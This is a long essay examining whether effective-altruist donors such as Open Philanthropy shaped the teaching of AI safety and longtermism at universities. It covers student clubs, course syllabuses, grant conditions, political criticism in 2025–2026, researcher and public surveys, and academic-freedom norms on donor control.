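In the last week of a programme he was leading, Dave asked the five participants to name the most pressing problem. One chose climate change, two chose global health and two chose AI safety. Neither of the two who chose AI safety had any background in AI, and Dave took this as a sign that something had gone wrong.

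Commenters were unimpressed, with good reason. Only two of the five people chose AI safety, and hardly anyone thinks a student needs training in climate science before worrying about the climate. It is more revealing that Dave then urged those two to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced programmes, and did not follow up with the other three.

In Dave's deliberately exaggerated summary, the early weeks of the programme cover charity and animals, and the later weeks cover existential risk, longtermism and AI. Students who like the later weeks stay, while those who preferred the earlier ones may conclude that there is no place for them. After a few years of this selection, a club can seem to have converted everyone when it has mostly kept the people who already agreed. Dave acknowledges this in his caveats, where he suspects that he overestimates how much discussion leaders influence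 anyone. Measuring how much beliefs change would take surveys and experiments.

The second former organiser had an "almost identical experience" to Dave's and left because others in the club would not engage with criticism of AI safety. An organiser at the University of Waterloo, in Canada, recognised none of it. The Waterloo group ran no introductory programme and paid nobody, and it helped students with projects such as a cheap air purifier. The organiser suggested "Columbia EA Needs Fixing" as a more accurate title. Dave had said from the start that he knew his own club best and had learned about others from organisers at selective American universities. His criticism probably applies best to clubs at such universities, which also received much of the attention and money.

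Scott and Wall-Feng watched a session of Harvard's introductory programme, and it felt to them like a class section. The students asked whether personal interests should affect which problem they worked on, the leaders were happy to discuss it, and nobody insisted on an answer. Their observation is better evidence than anyone's recollection, but one of the programme's chairs had steered them to the second week, which is about global health, and a session on AI would have been a harder test.

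Some people who run AI safety outreach share the worry about deference. They point out that many discussion leaders have little training in machine learning, so they repeat arguments they could not defend against an expert. A leader might tell a group that researchers see a real chance of catastrophe without mentioning how widely researchers disagree. Participants who have skimmed the reading accept the claim. The proposed remedies are modest, such as reading during the meeting and asking each person to argue the opposing side.

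At least one student in 34th Street Magazine both accepts the case for AI safety and criticises how it is taught. Samuel Ratnam attended Non-Trivial, a programme for high-school students that was also funded by Open Philanthropy. He said the worksheets feel as if they "indoctrinate you into an ideology", and that when he came back as a discussion leader he tried to "AI safety-pill" other people. Yet Ratnam now does alignment research, lives with others in the field, and can explain at length why he thinks misaligned systems would be hard to correct. He may have good reasons for his beliefs even if he has doubts about how he came to them.

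Deferring can do harm when a career depends on it. One Harvard student told the Crimson about a member who disliked computer science but kept studying it as the most effective use of their time. Hazem Hassan, who revived Penn's club, had planned to become an entrepreneur and give money away, but was considering AI safety instead. He did cite a specific reason, a forecasting study in which even the sceptical forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 7.6%. He also told the magazine that many people in the movement have mental health problems because they believe the world may end within ten years and nobody around them agrees.

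### Whether organisers conceal their aims

Concealment is the most serious of the three charges, and the fullest evidence for it comes from Stanford. When Gabriel Mukobi announced the Stanford AI Alignment group in the summer of 2022, he published a plan illustrated with a tree. The soil represented a broad group of students, and he would "funnel" the most promising of them up through the roots and trunk, according to the Anchorage Daily News. He wrote that "we'll prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" in order to limit the "reputational hazards" of a field that some people thought disreputable.

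"Unaligned" presumably meant professors who did not share the group's concerns. They were also the people on campus best able to explain the arguments' flaws to students. A more charitable reading is that a new club without a reputation wanted to establish itself before approaching hostile experts, and nothing in the quoted plan barred professors from attending. Either way, the plan fits a remark by Paul Edwards, who taught Stanford's class on human extinction. He thought the movement's online forums made up an "alternate universe" that left out the academic world.

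Mukobi's email that September about the credit-bearing, student-led seminar did not mention longtermism or effective altruism, the movement through which he had come to the subject. He had joined Stanford's effective altruism club when he was mainly worried about animals. The email did say that getting AI wrong could lead to "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment", so anyone who read all of it would have known that the seminar was about catastrophic risk rather than issues such as facial recognition.

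The evidence supports a charge of selective advertising better than one of secrecy. Mukobi had published the plan openly, and Gertler's reply linked to the group's syllabus. Seminar advertisements don't normally describe the intellectual background of the student teaching, and people can study AI safety without caring about effective altruism. But the movement supplied much of the reading and money around the club, and a student deciding whether to use degree credit on the seminar might have wanted to know that.

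Harvard organisers also thought about presentation. The Centre for Effective Altruism was preparing an office in Harvard Square, with an $8.9 million grant from Open Philanthropy for a five-year lease. Levin advised against putting "EA" in the office's name because this would invite "hypocrisy charges" about the expense. The office never opened because Open Philanthropy put the grant under review after the lease was signed. Nikola Jurkovic, the undergraduate group's president, posted a script for an "organic" conversation in which the organiser mentions wanting to choose a subject that does good and, if the other student seems keen, suggests a reading group. Salespeople and campus churches use the same technique, but the other student thinks the conversation is small talk.

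Organisers answered reporters' questions quite frankly. Levin compared spending on retreats to companies' spending on recruitment. Daniela Shuman, who helped run Harvard's introductory programme, said that $1,000 would be well spent if it persuaded five able people to do AI safety research instead of other AI research. When told that some people found the movement cultish, Mukobi said he understood the concern.

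Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the effective altruism club at the University of Toronto, told 34th Street Magazine that the Centre for Effective Altruism gave her club grant money and put her in touch with mentors she found "proselytize-y". The club was officially supposed only to introduce students to some ideas, but Lin found this hard to do without "making a normative claim" that they should choose their careers accordingly. She thought the ideas were interesting but resigned, saying she "didn't enjoy how instrumental I felt".

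She seems to have used "instrumental" to mean that the movement valued her for the recruits she could produce. Hassan, at Penn, cheerfully accepts that description of the role. He said the movement's justification for leading a club is that "you're gonna be multiplying your impact", because several converts can do more good than one person. He also hoped the club would be fun. When he asked for help on the forum, someone replied that the club could produce "value-aligned, high-agency kids". Lin and Hassan describe nearly the same job, and whether it is objectionable depends on whether the students at the meeting know about it.

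Some clubs now state their purpose openly. The home page of the Virginia AI Security Initiative, a student group at the University of Virginia, describes a community "dedicated to mitigating the risks of advanced AI", refers to existential risks, and offers members routes to mentors and careers in alignment and policy. The group did not hide its purpose from people who applied for its introductory fellowships in September 2026. But the same page calls these risks one of the most important issues of our time before applicants have done any of the reading, so a group can be open about its aims and still encourage deference.

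### How the groups have changed since 2023

Jessica, who led the Centre for Effective Altruism's work with university groups, replied to Dave in the comments on *University EA Groups Need Fixing*. She wrote that the Centre was already worried about poor reasoning and tested for it by putting counterarguments to organisers in interviews. Its most common reason for refusing to support a group, she said, was that the organisers agreed with the movement's ideas without understanding them. She apologised to Dave, who had attended one of the Centre's events, and called retreats "high-variance", but defended them as a rare chance for students to step back and consider large questions. She added that being paid had let her give up part-time jobs.

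The Centre had also stopped paying organisers stipends automatically. They now had to ask for one, and they received the full amount only at the end of the semester, after the Centre had checked their work. The Centre was considering ending stipends altogether. These changes were sensible, but the stipends were a minor source of money. Open Philanthropy's fellowship, which the Centre had no part in running, paid for most organisers' time.

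Another commenter, who was very worried about AI and had felt social pressure within the movement to hold particular beliefs, made a more far-reaching proposal. This person wanted AI safety to become a separate movement so that effective altruism could go back to treating how to do good as an open question. The commenter also saw an awkward incentive for local groups, because they can count new AI safety researchers far more easily than they can count people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. Others feared that after a split, each side would talk only to its own members.

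A similar split has since taken place. Kairos now funds and trains the AI safety groups and the Centre for Effective Altruism supports the others, though Coefficient Giving still funds both. A student who joins an AI safety group today can therefore tell the subject from the group's name, rather than first encountering it in the sixth week of a programme about charity.

The split does much less to reduce deference. A group devoted to AI safety attracts students who are already inclined towards it, and has no particular reason to ask them whether malaria matters more. Its mentors and money also come from an organisation that exists to bring people into the field. Lin's complaint about mentors could arise there just as easily.

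### The political version of the charge

In November 2025, a much broader version of the accusation of hidden recruitment appeared in national politics. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was blaming Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires linked to effective altruism. In this account, the donors had deceived the whole public, and students were at most a small part of their audience.

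Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI and traced more than $1 billion of their funding to a small circle of donors. She concluded that the network was "top down" and not a grassroots movement. Her map includes university laboratories but not their teaching, and a laboratory's funding sources do not show what its members put on a syllabus. Sacks also cited polls in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in their press, politics and recent economic history, so the gap alone is not evidence of donor influence.

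Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister". He said that most people who dislike AI worry about cheating, bias and jobs rather than the extinction risks that the donors talk about. If the donors had paid for a propaganda campaign, it had not persuaded most of these people to share the donors' concern. Adelstein added that a risk doesn't become less real because some rich people believe in it.

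The attacks resumed in September 2026, after prominent figures in AI called for slower development. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, said that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). A White House memo mocked effective altruists' concern for animals by accusing them of preferring "shrimp over families" (eNCA, 2026, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*).

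None of these statements contains evidence about a course. Scribner mentions universities only as one of the places where the movement grew in the 2010s. The officials were arguing about regulation and competition with China, so they had little reason to care what a Stanford seminar assigned. Mukobi's published plan would have supported their case better than anything they cited.

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published the most detailed version of this view in October 2026. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. The article focuses on *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by more than a thousand employees of AI companies, and on the two non-profits that helped organise it, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. It connects the non-profits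 to effective altruism through their leaders' former jobs, political donations and funders.

The links are real, but they are weak evidence of a coordinated campaign. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, has had an account on the movement's forum since 2015, spoke at one of its conferences in 2016 and was a director of Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Wang notes that Longview had received millions of dollars from the FTX Future Fund, but that fund collapsed in 2022, two years before Hedley became a director. Shared employers and donors show that people know one another and probably think alike. Proof that they coordinated would require evidence such as messages, meetings or instructions. These connections are also between advocacy groups, donors and politicians, so even a proven conspiracy among them would not show whether anyone had slanted a class.

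Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told eNCA that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them in good faith. He said that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis but global health has received much more money for years, and that equating the movement with AI safety would be false.

In a more combative reply, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) accused the critics themselves of coordination, arguing that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the attacks because they wanted AI left unregulated, and that some tabloid stories looked planted. Johnston conceded that many well-funded groups do try to spread warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism. If industry groups did amplify the charge, that would help explain how a complaint about student clubs and foundations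 reached the White House so quickly. It would not make the charge false, any more than Moskovitz's money makes the warnings about AI false.

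## The defence from funders, instructors and students

Funders, instructors and students defend the donor funding on four grounds: nobody else was paying for the subject, instructors chose their own material, worry about AI has spread far beyond the donors, and all teaching about AI has a funder. Each argument answers a different complaint, and some of the best evidence for one weakens another.

### Nobody else was paying

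Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told the Washington Post in 2023 that the catastrophic risks from AI "were not garnering sufficient attention from others", partly because people saw them as speculative. According to the Anchorage Daily News reprint, he compared them with pandemics, which the organisation had also worked on while they still seemed theoretical. Holden Karnofsky, its co-chief executive, had written that when Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016, people had little status or money to gain by focusing on the risks. On this reasoning, a philanthropist does the most good by funding work that may matter a great deal but nobody else will support yet.

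To create a new course, someone has to find readings, write lectures and usually give up another class, but departments tend to reserve staff time for courses their degrees require. Most research grants don't pay for teaching. The academics who assess proposals come mainly from established fields, so a subject with few specialists has few reviewers to vouch for it. A donor can avoid these obstacles by paying for a summer's preparation or a teaching buyout, and may be the course's only early source of money.

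Courses were indeed rare. In *About This Course*, the instructor of a winter 2024 graduate class on alignment believed it was only the fifth time a major university had taught the subject as a regular course. Three of the other four had begun within the previous six months. Many of the field's basic ideas were still scattered across the internet in forms that newcomers found hard to absorb or evaluate, and the instructor warned students that the class's organisation would be very experimental.

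Critics would reply that work on present harms needed money too. Levine agreed that harms such as algorithmic racism deserve a robust response, but said that both these harms and the catastrophic risks arise because AI systems don't behave as their programmers intended. Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy added that nobody treats concern about extreme sea-level rise as a distraction from today's dangerous weather.

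The claim that today's harms and catastrophic risks share a root is doubtful. The winter 2024 instructor, who takes catastrophic risk seriously, wrote that most of today's harms "flow directly from the things AI was designed to do". A company that analyses millions of customers' data threatens their privacy even when its software works as intended. Research on making AI systems obey their designers would do little to prevent that, though it might help with a hiring program that discriminates by accident. The instructor called both kinds of harm pressing, which is a good reason to teach both, but money for one won't necessarily help with the other.

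Levine's comparison with pandemics also has limits. Before 2020, a lecturer on pandemics could point to the influenza of 1918, as Stephen Luby at Stanford regularly did, but nobody could point to an AI catastrophe. The coronavirus showed that a neglected risk can be real, but many other speculative worries have come to nothing. AI has since produced some smaller warnings. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a report on a 2026 survey of people working in national security, refers to recent cybersecurity incidents in which humans lost control of advanced models.

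Some effective altruists now credit the early funders with drawing attention to the issue. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended the movement's New York conference in October 2026, told eNCA that without "those pioneers" nobody would take it very seriously today. He at first found the movement's interest in AI "a little bit off-putting" but now thinks that reaction was totally wrong. But Paul Edwards, who teaches with Luby, told the Post that ChatGPT and the rapid release of other models had convinced him there should be room to think about AI safety.

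The neglect argument is therefore strongest for the years before 2023. By spring 2025, Princeton students could take Henderson's *COS 598A* (2025), a computer science seminar on AI safety and alignment. UMass Amherst's *CS 690S* covers alignment in applications from robotics to language models and does not adopt a single definition of the term. A donor paying for another such course today would need a justification other than neglect.

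### Instructors chose their own material

In its call for course proposals, Open Philanthropy said it would be excited to fund teachers who took "original (including critical) perspectives". The grantees, including Ben Levinstein at Illinois, have said little in public about how they chose their readings, so their syllabuses are the best evidence of what they did with the money. (The conditions of the grants are a separate matter.)

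Daniel Brown's alignment course at the University of Utah is the clearest test of whether funding changed the teaching, because it existed before Open Philanthropy's grant in August 2023. Brown's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* (2022) describes a class on getting AI systems "to do what we, as humans, actually want them to do". The description for autumn 2023 uses the same words. Brown scheduled 28 class meetings that term. One, on the Monday before Thanksgiving, was about existential risk from AI, and one was about ethics. Most of the others covered technical methods, such as training a robot by demonstration or a language model by asking people which answers they prefer.

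At Princeton, Calvin Baker acknowledged the grant when he posted the reading list for the seminar he taught with Adam Elga. Baker's *New Princeton course on longtermism* (2023) sets aside one week of 11 for AI. That week's required reading included two pieces by Joe Carlsmith on the danger of power-seeking AI, and a reply by Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan that questions whether avoiding extinction from AI is an urgent priority. Another week was titled "Longtermism: for and against". But the course began and ended with books by longtermists, with Toby Ord's *The Precipice* assigned in the first week and again in the last, alongside William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*.

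Jake Nebel received $33,000 over two years for a course at the University of Southern California, according to Open Philanthropy's *University of Southern California Course Development Support*. In *Seminar on Longtermism*, Nebel promises "arguments for and against" longtermism, and none of the 13 topics is AI. Several topics are serious difficulties for longtermists, including "cluelessness", the worry that nobody can foresee what an action will do in the far future, and "fanaticism", the tendency of some theories to let a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh everything else.

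Longtermists themselves discuss these objections, and MacAskill co-wrote one of the papers that raise them. Neither Timnit Gebru nor Émile Torres is on Nebel's list. A student could finish the seminar knowing the best technical arguments against longtermism and nothing about the charge that it serves the interests of the rich. A philosopher could fairly answer that a graduate seminar on the logical foundations of a view doesn't need to cover the politics of its supporters.

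Two other grantees gave students some distance from the donor's outlook. Travis Timmerman begins his Seton Hall University seminar, *PHI 3911 Longtermism*, by introducing longtermism as a "recent social and philosophical movement" that grew out of effective altruism. Jared Moore's *Philosophy of AI* course at the University of Washington starts with the question of what it means to think, and lists alignment as one of eight concepts, along with consciousness, causation and learning.

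David Manley's "Changing the World", at the University of Michigan, is much closer to what critics describe. *EA course syllabus David Manley's Changing the World* tells students that we "tend to lead with our hearts when trying to do good" and should instead compare problems rigorously. The early readings include Peter Singer on the duty to help distant strangers and a chapter of MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*. The course ends by asking how one person can make the most difference through a career, volunteering or donations. Manley was open about this, and a philosopher may teach a view he finds convincing. Still, the course teaches students to use the donor's way of choosing causes as well as to examine it.

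Luby had the idea for Stanford's class on human extinction himself. He had worried about such risks for years, and told Stanford News that a university training future leaders should take them seriously (*Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord*, 2020). He contacted Edwards in the summer of 2017, and they first taught the class in spring 2019, according to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020). Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the initiative that grew out of the class in December 2019.

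The money did not turn the course into a class about AI. The spring 2020 syllabus, Edwards and Luby's *Preventing Human Extinction* (2020), gave two lectures to each of the four threats by the sixth week: pandemics, nuclear war, environmental destruction and AI. For the first AI lecture, students read about autonomous weapons and about China's use of AI as a challenge to democracy. The second covered superintelligence and relied on *Life 3.0* by Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Before any of these lectures, students had to read a chapter on the "millennial tendencies" in people's responses to apocalyptic threats, a useful warning in a class of this kind.

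The two professors also disagreed with each other in public. By 2023 Luby seemed persuaded by the warnings about AI, and had reordered his AI lessons to help students see the imminent risks. Edwards still thought climate change was the bigger threat. Asked whether AI could take over enough computers to end humanity, he told the Post, "Not happening." He said this while helping to run an initiative that had received more than $1.5 million from a donor with the opposite view, which is strong evidence that the donor did not require agreement.

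But the example of Brown and Luby complicates the wider defence. Their courses look independent mainly because they began without Open Philanthropy's money, which also suggests that a determined professor could teach the subject without it. Grants may still have made the courses larger, better or more likely to continue.

### What students say they gained

Students who like the clubs often talk about technical work. The Harvard Crimson reported that the Harvard AI Safety Team had 35 members from Harvard and MIT, and roughly 50 others in its fellowship programme. Their projects included detecting abnormal behaviour in AI systems and finding which components produce a particular behaviour. Xander Davies, the team's founder, wanted to create the intellectual community he wished he had had when he first became interested in the field. He called AI safety "an interesting technical problem" and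 possibly one of the most important of the age.

A student could enjoy that problem without holding any view about the far future. Davies and his deputy, Max Nadeau, described AI systems failing in ordinary ways, by stating falsehoods confidently and writing insecure code. Stephen Casper, an MIT graduate student and member of the group, worried that technological progress could put great power "into the hands of very few people", a fear that many critics of the donors share.

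The Post reported that the clubs also trained students in machine learning and helped them find jobs at AI start-ups and safety non-profits. It said 100 students had completed the Stanford group's discussion programmes. Universities routinely advertise courses by the careers they lead to, so helping students find jobs is not suspicious in itself. But many of the non-profit jobs also depend on EA-linked funders, so a student who takes one may rely on the same donors for years.

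The Stanford class also changed some students' plans. Luby and Edwards expected about 40 students in 2019 and got almost 100. Vinjai Vale told Stanford News that the class had led to an interest in AI's technical and regulatory problems. Another student, Rashid Al-Abri, said it had given him a new way of thinking about climate change and nuclear war. Amy Dunphy, who helped with the existential risks initiative, told The Stanford Daily that the initiative was trying to build a community of people who approached the problem from different angles and enjoyed one another's company.

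These students' accounts show that the programmes gave some people skills, friends and interesting work. But the students are not a fair sample of everyone who attended, because they all chose to take part and stayed, and reporters had little reason to look for people who lost interest after two sessions. The former organisers who regretted joining are not a fair sample either.

Members of the wider effective altruism movement made a related point when they answered its political critics in November 2026. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian non-profit, told eNCA that it is "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement", whose members interpret those values differently. Sjir Hoeijmakers, head of the charity platform Giving What We Can, welcomed the movement's lack of a leader, even if its story sometimes goes untold. Their description fits the students who came for the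 research and kept their own opinions. But Hoeijmakers also said the movement was now large enough to be "really influencing the world", which is why outsiders want to know what it pays for.

### The concern has spread beyond the donors

In 2015 a professor who lectured on extinction from AI might have had to explain why the topic deserved an hour. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes the question as having moved "from the margins to mainstream scientific and policy debate". Defenders argue that a subject can't be one movement's ideology if so many outsiders take it seriously. (The 10% in the paper's title comes from asking 241 language models for an estimate. They learned from human writing, so their answer is not independent evidence.)

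The best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who received that wording. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very large numbers. Opinion has since moved towards caution. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

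A team at University College London got a very different picture by asking a different question. They invited more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries to say, in their own words, what worried them most about AI. Few seem to have been preoccupied with extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives the result in its headline, "Our survey suggests not".

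The results are compatible, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation. The 2023 survey is evidence against the claim that only a fringe takes the risk seriously. The London survey supports critics who say that donors have ranked extinction too high, since most researchers would apparently choose to put other concerns first.

The American public is more alarmed than the researchers were in 2023. In a September poll of 2,064 adults for Politico, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one (The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Majorities of both Kamala Harris's and Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk. In a CBS poll the same month, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to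 harm people, though they wanted to slow development rather than stop it (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% thought so. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers.

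Scientists who do not need the donors' money have given similar warnings. In January 2024, Geoffrey Hinton spoke by video to "Are We Doomed?", a University of Chicago course taught by an astrophysicist and a sociologist. Galchen (2024), in *Are We Doomed?*, found him cheerful and apparently certain that things would go terribly wrong soon. "I timed my life perfectly," Hinton told the class, explaining that he would die before the end. Galchen reports that the students also studied nuclear war, climate change and misinformation, with materials that included a United Nations climate report, *Dr. Strangelove* and a novel by Ursula K. Le Guin. According to Shapira, a 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI was also signed by Moshe Vardi, a Rice University computer scientist who has warned about automation and jobs for over ten years.

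Other examples are less independent than they look. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) know the technology well, and many had a financial reason to keep quiet. But effective altruists, as Forlini notes, have taken jobs at these companies for years because they worry about AI. Some signatories therefore probably came from the movement whose influence is in dispute. IST's opinion survey was also supported by a donor, the Future of Life Institute.

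The donors may also be partly responsible for the spread of concern. They paid for research, advocacy and journalism as well as courses, so a critic can treat the public's worry in 2026 as evidence that the campaign worked. A simpler influence may be the public calls to slow down that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI made before the September polls. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders sincerely believed their warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

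Opinion in 2026 therefore can't settle whether somebody designed a good course in 2019. Teachers have to choose readings using what people know at the time, and a lucky guess can later look like foresight. The 2023 survey is more useful here because it dates from October of that year, while Brown, Elga and Baker were teaching. Many AI researchers then considered extinction a real possibility, so a professor who spent a week on it was well within respectable opinion. Teaching that researchers agreed it was the main danger would have gone beyond the evidence.

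### Someone pays for all teaching about AI

The simplest defence is the parity argument. Every course has a funder, whether that is a government, students paying tuition or a wealthy graduate, and technology companies support many academics who teach about AI. If money from a donor with strong views were enough to discredit a course, few courses would be credible. On this view, the test of a course is whether what the teacher tells students is true, which nobody can learn from a list of grants.

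In *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan made a similar complaint about his colleagues. He found their published attacks on the movement "derisive and contemptuous in tone", weakly argued, and at least as concerned with the people as with the ideas. McMahan was mainly defending efforts to reduce suffering from poverty and disease, and he knew of no philosophical critic who rejected that goal. His point applies less easily to AI, where critics do dispute the goal, or at least its priority.

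Parity is a good answer to anyone who argues that extinction risk must be a fantasy because billionaires worry about it, but a poor answer to a complaint about proportion. If a university's only course on AI and society spent nine of its 12 weeks on extinction, students would leave with little idea of how AI affects hiring, policing or schools, even if every lecture were accurate.

The time a course spends on a risk should depend on the size of the risk, but also on how much there is to learn about it, what students can do about it and what else their university teaches. A 5% chance of human extinction would be enormous compared with most dangers that universities teach about, and could justify a great deal of class time. A seminar called "Alignment" can reasonably spend every week on alignment if students can study discrimination by AI systems in another course at their university.

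An instructor can also assign both sides and still lean towards one. In a comment on *How my students think about AI*, a teacher at an American state university described assigning both "AI 2027", a forecast of rapid and dangerous progress, and "AI as Normal Technology", which argues that AI will change society much more gradually. The teacher admitted having "focused mostly on the negatives", especially existential risk. Nothing in the comment suggests that a donor paid for the class, so this emphasis can come from a teacher's own convictions.

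The courses that Open Philanthropy did fund mostly did not give AI a disproportionate amount of time. Existential risk from AI took up one meeting of 28 in Brown's class, AI took up one week of 11 at Princeton, and Nebel left it out. The donor's broader outlook was much more prominent, since longtermism is the whole subject of Nebel's seminar and most of Elga and Baker's. Students could see that from the titles, and the courses were optional.

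The parity argument is also hard to reconcile with the neglect argument. When many funders with different aims pay for a subject, a student who gets a slanted course from one can balance it with a course from another. If Open Philanthropy was almost the only organisation paying for such courses in the early years, students had fewer alternatives, and its choice of whom to fund mattered more then than it would now.

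## Whether donors control what is taught

Donors have some influence over what students hear when they choose which teachers to pay. They have control if a contract also gives them a say over readings or hiring, which universities treat as far more serious. Control is also easier to establish than influence because it usually appears in writing. Open Philanthropy's published conditions for its course grants gave it no such power. Several other donors to American universities have had it, and a critic of AI safety funding would need to find terms like those in their agreements to show control.

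### What professional bodies allow

In its summary of its 1966 statement on university government, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), which defends academic freedom in the United States, gives faculty "primary responsibility" for curriculum, subject matter and methods of instruction. The AAUP later spent four years preparing a 368-page set of principles on industry funding. During that work, it concluded that government and non-profit grants raise the same issues, so charitable foundations are not exempt.

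University fundraisers have a similar rule. The Council for Advancement and Support of Education tells its members that a donor may not keep "any explicit or implicit control" over a gift once the university has accepted it. Rae Goldsmith, then a vice president of the council, told Inside Higher Ed that donors could still offer advice and universities could ask for it, as long as the university made the key decisions about hiring.

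The Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) is stricter. Its *Guiding Principles for University Collaborations* (2012) would give funders no voice in academic matters, not even an advisory one. Under these principles, agreements worth more than $250,000 should be public, and donors should have only limited power to end funding early, because the threat of withdrawal can put "covert pressure" on researchers. Corporate funding of a department also should not change the curriculum. If that rule applied to every donor, it would forbid any grant for a new course, even one that professors had wanted to teach for years.

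In *Universities Wide Open for Business*, CAUT examined 12 agreements for research and teaching programmes at Canadian universities and judged that only a few followed these principles. In most cases the university had never released the documents.

Two critics of donor power, retired Florida State University psychologist Kent Miller and Ray Bellamy, a surgeon who teaches there, offer a simpler test in AAUP's *Fine Print, Restrictive Grants, and Academic Freedom*. They accept that a donor may name the general area of a gift and receive an account of how the university spent it, "but nothing beyond that". A funder that passes a test set by its likely opponents has a fairly good defence against the charge of control.

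### The conditions of the course grants

Academics applying for a course grant from Open Philanthropy proposed a course on one of its listed topics. They sent a one-page outline, a short list of possible readings, an enrolment estimate, a budget and a CV. Staff could share the application with outside advisers. Other things being equal, Open Philanthropy preferred courses likely to attract many students, but it would also fund a small seminar that suited its aims especially well.

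Open Philanthropy saw some of a course's readings before it decided whether to fund it. Staff could reject a proposal because they disliked its reading list, and nobody outside would know. Once a teacher had the grant, the conditions were loose. Open Philanthropy expected ideas about a course to change during the writing and would not treat the details of the outline as binding, but it wanted teachers to keep to the proposed topic unless it had agreed to a change.

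Open Philanthropy described the content it wanted as well as the topics. It asked for alignment courses that would discuss the risks, "especially potential existential risks", then explore technical research and examine how it bears on the problem. Teachers could treat existential risk lightly and still get funding, as Daniel Brown did for a class at Utah with a single meeting on the subject. For longtermism, Open Philanthropy welcomed courses that debated the view, as well as courses on what a longtermist policymaker or philanthropist should favour. The latter could take the view for granted and spend the semester on its implications.

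Applicants did not have to copy the courses that Open Philanthropy admired, but they could use them as a guide to what it might fund. According to a footnote in an earlier copy of its call for applications, some of the teachers it gave as examples worked for organisations that it funded. They included Stuart Russell, who led the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Hilary Greaves, who led the Global Priorities Institute.

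After the course, the teacher had to send Open Philanthropy:

- the syllabus
- the final exam or paper, if the university allowed it
- enrolment figures
- student evaluations
- half a page on what teaching the course had been like

Open Philanthropy encouraged teachers to put their syllabuses online and hoped they would teach the course at least three times, but it required neither.

Most of this is ordinary reporting. The exam and the student evaluations go beyond an account of how a university spent the money, because they show what students had to know to pass and what they thought of the teacher. On a strict reading, Open Philanthropy therefore fails Miller and Bellamy's test here. But the documents arrived after the course ended, so they could only affect what the donor did next, including whether it paid the same person again.

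Open Philanthropy did fund at least one teacher again. In November 2021 it recommended $85,000 for the journalist Michael Specter to co-teach a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with the biologist Kevin Esvelt and to develop a seminar for science journalists, according to Open Philanthropy's *Michael Specter — Course Development Support*. In September 2022 it added $110,000 for the same two courses, according to its *Michael Specter — Existential Risk Courses at MIT*. The two grants total $195,000, more than the combined cost of the courses at Princeton, Illinois, Utah and Washington. Neither page includes the staff's assessment of the first year's teaching.

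Open Philanthropy's limit on overheads also reduced its leverage over universities. It would pay a university no more than 10% of a course's direct costs for overheads, which is at most about $3,600 of a $40,000 grant. A dean would be unlikely to compromise the curriculum for that sum, although an individual teacher might care a great deal about a summer's salary.

Open Philanthropy was still inviting applications for course grants in 2023, on a page that gave 29 September 2023 as the next deadline for one of its scholarships. The programme later closed, but the closure notice is undated.

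### Power over appointments

The Charles Koch Foundation, set up by a billionaire industrialist who promotes free-market economics, had much more power at Florida State University. In 2008, it agreed to give $1.5 million towards a $6.59 million programme, mostly for posts in economics. The foundation picked a three-member advisory board in consultation with the head of the economics department. All three were economists, and two worked at Florida State.

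The board reviewed candidates twice. It first decided which people on a faculty committee's list qualified for the money, and once cut 50 names to 17. After the professors chose a finalist, the foundation would pay for the post only if the board approved that person.

Eric Barron, who became president after the university signed, told Inside Higher Ed that professors had proposed, interviewed and selected everyone they hired. If the advisory board refused a candidate, the university could still hire that person with other money. Barron asked whether it would be undue influence if a donor paid for sacred music, the faculty proposed a jazz musician, and the board said no.

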